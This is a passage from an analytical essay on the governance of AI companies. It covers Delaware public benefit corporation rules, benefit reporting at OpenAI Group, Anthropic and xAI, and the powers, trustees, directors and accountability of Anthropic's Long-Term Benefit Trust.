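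A single pension fund could also sue, so Alexander's argument about investors who own the whole market has a practical application here. Many such funds will own far more than $2 million of Anthropic. They might not sue, though, because an injunction that delayed a model might immediately lower the price of their Anthropic shares, while the benefit to the rest of their holdings would be uncertain.

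Delaware also generally requires stockholders who bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, to have owned shares at the time of the decision they object to. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares on 19 November therefore couldn't bring one over how the company trained or released its earlier models.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's purpose, seems unable to sue under section 367. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the company's certificate, found that the trust owned one share of Class T stock in October. That share has no economic rights and no market, so it falls far short of both thresholds. The trust would have to rely on its power over the board.

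### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI Group's certificate adopts the charity's mission as its public benefit. Cooley GO counts the two years from the day a company becomes a PBC, which would make OpenAI Group's first benefit statement due by 28 October 2027. Its agreement with California separately requires a yearly public report, which should come sooner. If OpenAI wrote that report carefully, it could reuse much of the material in the benefit statement.

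Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The company was founded in early 2021, and if it has been a PBC from the start, it should have sent its stockholders at least two benefit statements by now. None seems to have become public, and the charter doesn't appear to require Anthropic to publish them.

So nobody outside Anthropic knows what objectives its board set for humanity's benefit, what standards it adopted or whether it judged that it met them. Anthropic publishes other material, including research, policies and safety reports on its models, and some of it is likely to be more informative than a benefit statement. But the statement is the only document in which the directors themselves must set goals for the public benefit and assess the results.

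The listing should end most of this privacy without any change in the law. On a two-year cycle from early 2021, Anthropic's next statement would be due in early 2027. It must go to the stockholders, and anyone can now buy a share for about $100, so a journalist could get the statement by buying a share and holding it until then. Delaware law also lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, including recent communications to stockholders generally, so a new investor could probably ask for the 2025 statement as well.

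Anthropic's promises to give money away will be the easiest part to measure. It has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, Ortutay reports, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price, and its founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. A board could report the exact amounts given under both pledges, but they would not show whether the company had developed AI responsibly, which is the benefit named in its charter.

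Few precedents exist for how a large listed PBC reports. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which became a PBC in 2021, eight years after it went public. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and the board of a company that sells glasses or insurance rarely has to choose between its business and public safety.

### How xAI left the form

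xAI's stated mission was to "understand the universe". CNBC reported in August 2025, from Nevada's corporate records, that the company had ended its benefit status by May 2024. Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI was still pending at that point, so xAI dropped its own public purpose while its founder was accusing a rival of abandoning one.

xAI had to change its state filings to do this, but it didn't have to tell the public. Anyone could have looked up the records, and for more than a year few people seem to have done so. Journalists had good reason to check the status of a prominent AI company. A smaller company's change might never have been noticed.

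Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* describes xAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC), although it cites a book published in May 2025, a year after xAI gave up that status. The commentary calls the PBC form a successful kind of "ethics-washing" that lets AI companies avoid closer oversight, and it criticizes the large data center xAI built in Memphis as an example. xAI began using the data center after it had stopped being a benefit corporation, so Memphis is a poor example of how a benefit corporation behaves. But the mistaken description supports the commentary's broader complaint, since xAI was still getting credit for a legal commitment it no longer had.

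xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's investors receive financial reports that xAI never had to publish, but no benefit statement.

| | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Delaware PBC since October 2025 | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation until 2024 |
| Next benefit statement due | By 28 October 2027 | Probably early 2027 | None |
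| Duty to report to the public on its benefit | Yearly, under its agreement with California | None apparent | None |
| Smallest stake for a suit over the balancing duty | 2%, or about $17 billion | $2 million | No such duty |

### Leaving the form in Delaware

A Delaware company can give up PBC status more easily now than when Alexander wrote his guidebook, when section 363 required approval from the holders of two-thirds of the shares. Delaware removed that special vote in 2020, so the usual rule for amending a charter applies. The board proposes the change, and a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires more.

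At Anthropic, the co-founders' company could alone supply the majority needed to drop public benefit status, because its Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes. Public stockholders couldn't outvote it in either direction, even if they all voted together. However, the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust generally elects most of the directors. Anthropic also couldn't drop the status as quietly as xAI did, because a listed company has to put such an amendment to a public vote.

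OpenAI Group would find it harder to drop its PBC status. Doing so would almost certainly count as changing its mission, because its certificate of incorporation lists the mission as the company's public benefit. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

The remaining part of section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. This gives the OpenAI Foundation one small protection, since OpenAI Group couldn't absorb it through a merger. OpenAI Group could still try to buy the Foundation's assets, but a sale would raise the question of fair value that the attorneys general spent a year on.

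### Whether the legal form matters

Lévesque based her doubts about legal form on a comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company that she published in November 2026 with the AI Now Institute, a research group. She finds that all three companies start from the belief that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, but that their need for capital leads them to settle conflicts in favor of financial interest.

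Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing she cites. A company that is losing money needs investors, and a board that often put the public benefit ahead of investors' returns would find it harder to raise its next funding round.

If she is right, a better benefit statement would not be enough to enforce a mission. The statement goes to stockholders, who are the source of the pressure, and only stockholders can sue over the balance it describes. The people with the strongest reason to object to a careless release may own no shares. Enforcement would have to come from someone who doesn't need the company to make money, such as a regulator or an attorney general, or from a board that investors can't replace.

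Her conclusion may be a little too strong. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 at some commercial cost. These cases show that OpenAI doesn't always put its financial interest first, at least in the short run. They don't prove that its legal form made the difference, because managers at an ordinary corporation might have done the same to protect its reputation.

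Anthropic and OpenAI could make it easier to judge whether they are meeting their public benefit goals, and Delaware would not need to change its law. Section 366 already lets a public benefit corporation's charter or bylaws require a yearly public statement and the use of a third-party standard. Each company could say, without revealing trade secrets, what its board means by benefiting humanity and how it would know if it had failed.

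## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic decided early on that being a PBC wouldn't be enough. The law lets a PBC's directors weigh the public's interests against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors still have more reason to please investors than to please anyone else. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in September 2023, explains that the company had therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one with power over the board but no money in the company.

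### What the trust is for

Anthropic's reasoning starts from externalities, the good or bad effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. A customer can refuse Anthropic's terms or ask for a lower price, but someone harmed by a criminal's use of an AI model had no chance to do either. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large externalities and thought that law and custom had not yet adapted to them.

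The trust has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic responsibly strikes the three-way balance required of a PBC, so they have no general instruction to put safety first. OpenAI Group's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, but Anthropic's published account of the trust contains no similar rule for trustees.

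Anthropic wants the trustees to concentrate on rare decisions with extreme consequences, and does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial ones. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders have good reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against foreign governments, before they race to release it.

### From one director to four

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

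The stock let the trust elect more directors in stages, as Anthropic passed certain dates and fundraising milestones. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who worked on the design, gives the sequence as one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The board has since grown to seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of them to February 2026, more than a year before that deadline.

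Anthropic moved gradually because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on 17 September 2026, without changing the trust's powers. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share has no expiry date. The co-founders' Class F share, by contrast, disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

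The trust also has a right to advance notice before Anthropic takes certain actions that could greatly change the business. In the company's certificate of incorporation, loops found two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares.

It is less clear whether the trustees can stop such an action. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's own account mentions only that the trustees receive advance notice. Both descriptions can be true if the trustees block decisions through the directors they elect, which is how loops understands the arrangement. For example, if Anthropic planned to hand its best model to another company, the trustees would hear about it beforehand and could urge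 their directors to vote against it, or replace directors who wouldn't. That would work only if their directors had enough votes.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Anthropic says the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can give its views on the choice but has no vote.

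| Trustee | Background | Appointed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
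| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

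Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced Bernanke's appointment. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Cuéllar's case shows another. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he spent about seven months as a trustee and then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the trust to take the job, and nothing suggests he acted improperly. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Anthropic could deal with this by promising not to hire trustees for a year or two after they leave, although it would sometimes lose a good candidate.

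The trust's expertise has also changed. In 2023 it included Christiano, an AI alignment specialist who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. None of the four trustees serving in late 2026 is known mainly for work on AI safety. This supports the view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former central banker may still be better than an alignment researcher at telling a powerful company to wait. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they can ask specialists for advice. But they would need to know enough to recognize when Anthropic's own specialists were wrong, which is harder without a trustee from the field.

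### The directors it has elected

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Role in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | None; resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |
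| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |

Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, only that stockholders and the trust elect its board. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held the three seats that stockholders filled, so loops inferred that the trust had chosen him.

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined, as Tokenfeed's *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO to board and Trust picks now hold majority* reported. They then held four of the seven seats. The majority lasted only until Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest. The trustees hadn't replaced him by 7 October, and a Reuters account of the board's main roles later that month mentioned no successor. The trust has the right to elect a majority, but its appointees were only half of the sitting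 directors when loops last counted them.

Holding half the board seats gave the trust's appointees much less control than it suggests, because under the certificate in force in early October, Anthropic's chief executive normally broke ties. If the three trust appointees had voted one way and the other three directors, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had voted the other, Amodei would have decided the matter.

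The vacancy came while Anthropic was preparing to go public and planning to give its founders 50.1% of the general vote, as Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 25 September. Delaware law requires a board to approve such a charter change. The trust's directors may well have supported the plan, since a founder who shares the mission may protect it better than a fund manager would. But the trustees had let their majority lapse just before the largest change to the company's control since they gained that majority, and they haven't publicly explained why.

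Since the public offering, the founders' share has been large enough to decide the three seats that stockholders fill. The trustees fill three more, but the founders will probably control the committee that must consent to the seventh, so neither side can form a majority alone.

Requiring both sides to agree on the deciding seat is a reasonable way to find a director they both trust, but the seat could stay empty if they can't agree. The board would then be split three to three, and the founders would win any tie if the new charter still gives the chief executive the casting vote. In that case, the founders could gain more from withholding consent than the trustees could.

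Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee, one of the usual safeguards for outside investors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Reuters account published by KSL, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. The committee must receive notice before the trustees appoint a new trustee. Although the trust was designed to be independent of management, its power to elect most of the board has made it easier for an executive to sit on this committee.

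### How stockholders can overrule the trustees

Anthropic expects most changes to the trust to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. A "failsafe" also lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the trust is an experiment and nobody is likely to get such a design right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because by then Anthropic should have less need to correct mistakes and the decisions should matter more.

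Neither Anthropic's announcement of the failsafe nor the certificate gave percentages. According to loops, the certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. From this, loops concluded that the means of bypassing the trustees must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust, which wasn't public at the time. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic published its registration statement, the Wall Street Journal still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed.

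How easily the founders could overrule the trustees depends heavily on the missing number. Suppose, for illustration, that the failsafe counted votes the way Anthropic's general stockholder votes do now. The founders' share would supply 50.1% of the votes. With a threshold of two-thirds, the founders could overrule the trustees fairly easily. They would need about a third of the remaining votes, and they already hold some of those because each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. With a threshold of 85%, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes, so the trust would be protected unless most other investors sided with them.

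Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. Business Standard had described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Reuters's account of the statement covers several of the trust's arrangements but gives no percentage for the failsafe.

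If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors are no longer the main threat to the trust, because the people who could override the trustees work at Anthropic or founded it. After the offering and a private share sale, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4%, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters.

That may be better for the mission, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also have a lot of money at stake. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give most of it away. Employees also don't reliably side with the people overseeing their boss. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

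Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission acquires the Class T stock. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, but these offer little protection because they let directors strike almost any informed and rational balance between the public's interests and profit.

### Who could take the trustees to court

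An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up, and they can sue a trustee who mishandles the property. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Courts traditionally refused to uphold most purpose trusts because nobody could make the trustees carry out the purpose, but they upheld charitable trusts, which the attorney general could enforce. Delaware's trust statute now also permits noncharitable purpose trusts and lets a person named in the trust document or appointed by a court enforce them.

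Anthropic describes its trust as a purpose trust under Delaware's common law. The phrase probably distinguishes it from a Delaware "statutory trust", a business entity that founders create by filing a certificate with the state. People can set up a common law trust by signing a private document. This would explain why loops found that the trust doesn't have to make any public filings.

Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the trust agreement gives the power to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company's equity for long enough. They didn't state the required percentage or length of time.

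The company and its stockholders are poorly placed to protect the public. If the trustees became too friendly with management and stopped caring about catastrophic risks, the company would have no reason to complain. Stockholders would be more likely to sue trustees who cared too much about such risks and too little about profit. An individual trustee might protect the public better, because trust law ordinarily allows one trustee to sue the others for a breach. But that trustee would have to object strongly enough to sue colleagues who decide each year whether to reappoint him or her.

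The attorney general's role depends mainly on whether the trust is charitable. A charitable trust must have only charitable purposes, but Anthropic's trustees must also consider stockholders' financial interests, so a Delaware court would probably not treat the trust as a charity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings could argue that "the long-term benefit of humanity" is as charitable an aim as OpenAI's, and that she already represents humanity in OpenAI's case. But OpenAI's nonprofit dedicated all of its assets to its mission, whereas Anthropic's trust owns one share in a business that anyone can invest in for profit.

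The trust does not protect Anthropic itself from state legal action. An attorney general could investigate the company under the consumer and nuisance laws that California used against OpenAI, but such a case would concern Anthropic's conduct toward the public, not whether its trustees had done their job.

The IRS probably has little influence over Anthropic's trust. The agency's main power over OpenAI's nonprofit is revoking a valuable tax exemption. The trust's stock in Anthropic has no economic rights and pays no dividends, so the trust may have no income to exempt. If it does have income, it would owe tax and file returns like other trusts, but the public can't inspect those returns as it can a charity's Form 990.

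### What the trust has to report

The trust has no publicly known duty to report on its work to the public, the stockholders or any government. Its only known reporting duty is to notify Anthropic before the trustees appoint someone new. The trust agreement may require other reports, but they would be private.

The trustees receive much more information than they make public. Besides notice of major actions, they should get Anthropic's benefit statement, because the trust is a stockholder. Anthropic said when Fontaine joined that the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on AI's benefits and risks. Outsiders don't know what advice the trustees have given, whether Anthropic followed it, or how often they meet.

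Most of what the public knows about the trust comes from Anthropic, which announces new trustees and directors on its website. The public offering has led to more disclosure because a listed company must tell investors who controls it. For example, it revealed the consent requirement for the seventh director. loops read the certificate closely in early October and described four directors elected by the trust, but mentioned no such condition. Either Anthropic introduced the condition for the offering or it was in a private agreement. In both cases, it became public because investors needed to know who controls the board, not through the trust's own reporting duties.

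### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety commitments, made the best-known argument against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic cited the trust as evidence that it could put safety ahead of profit while keeping the details private. The little that Anthropic and its lawyers had published suggested that stockholders could overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic hadn't shown that the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked.

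His argument doesn't depend on stockholders using the failsafe. Trustees who know that a particular group can remove their powers have a reason to avoid any decision that would unite that group against them. The trust could appear to work well for years, with regular appointments and no quarrels, and still be unable to resist the company on an important decision.

Anthropic had given most of its answer before he wrote. It called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to offer the design as a model for other companies. Its lawyers presented the failsafe as protection for stockholders against trustees who misuse their position. Some kind of override is sensible, because five people who have no money in the company and choose their own successors could do a lot of damage to a business they misunderstood.

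But this answer doesn't explain why the percentages had to be private. Publishing a voting threshold wouldn't reveal a trade secret or help a rival build a better model. Stein-Perlman had the stronger case on this point. If the threshold was high, Anthropic could have answered him by publishing it.

The appointments since then are evidence against the strongest version of his claim, that the trust is powerless. The trust has put four people on the board, and its directors hold important positions there. Hastings leads the independent directors, and Liddell and Narasimhan sit on the committee responsible for safety and risk. Narasimhan's experience at a drug company is relevant because drug companies also have to decide when a potentially harmful product is safe enough to sell.

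The appointments are weaker evidence of whether the trust is independent. The trustees have mostly chosen prominent executives whom almost any large company would be glad to have on its board. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed both Bernanke and Stubbs to the trust itself. The trustees have had no public dispute with the founders, the board or the investors, so nobody has seen what happens when they disagree. Good relations may mean that Anthropic has behaved well and the trustees have had nothing to object to, but outsiders could not tell this apart from a reluctance to object.

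loops raised another possible limit on their independence. The certificate mentions a "Voting Agreement" that the trust appears to have joined, and it could oblige the trustees to use their votes in certain ways. That agreement wasn't public in early October either. loops urged Anthropic to publish both it and the trust agreement, and thought that the company might do so as part of the public offering.

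The founders' departure may eventually test the trust more than a dispute would. Once their Class F share disappears, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. That would give unusual power to five people who choose one another and, as far as the public knows, report to nobody. The concern would then be less that stockholders can overrule the trustees too easily than that nobody else can hold them to their purpose.
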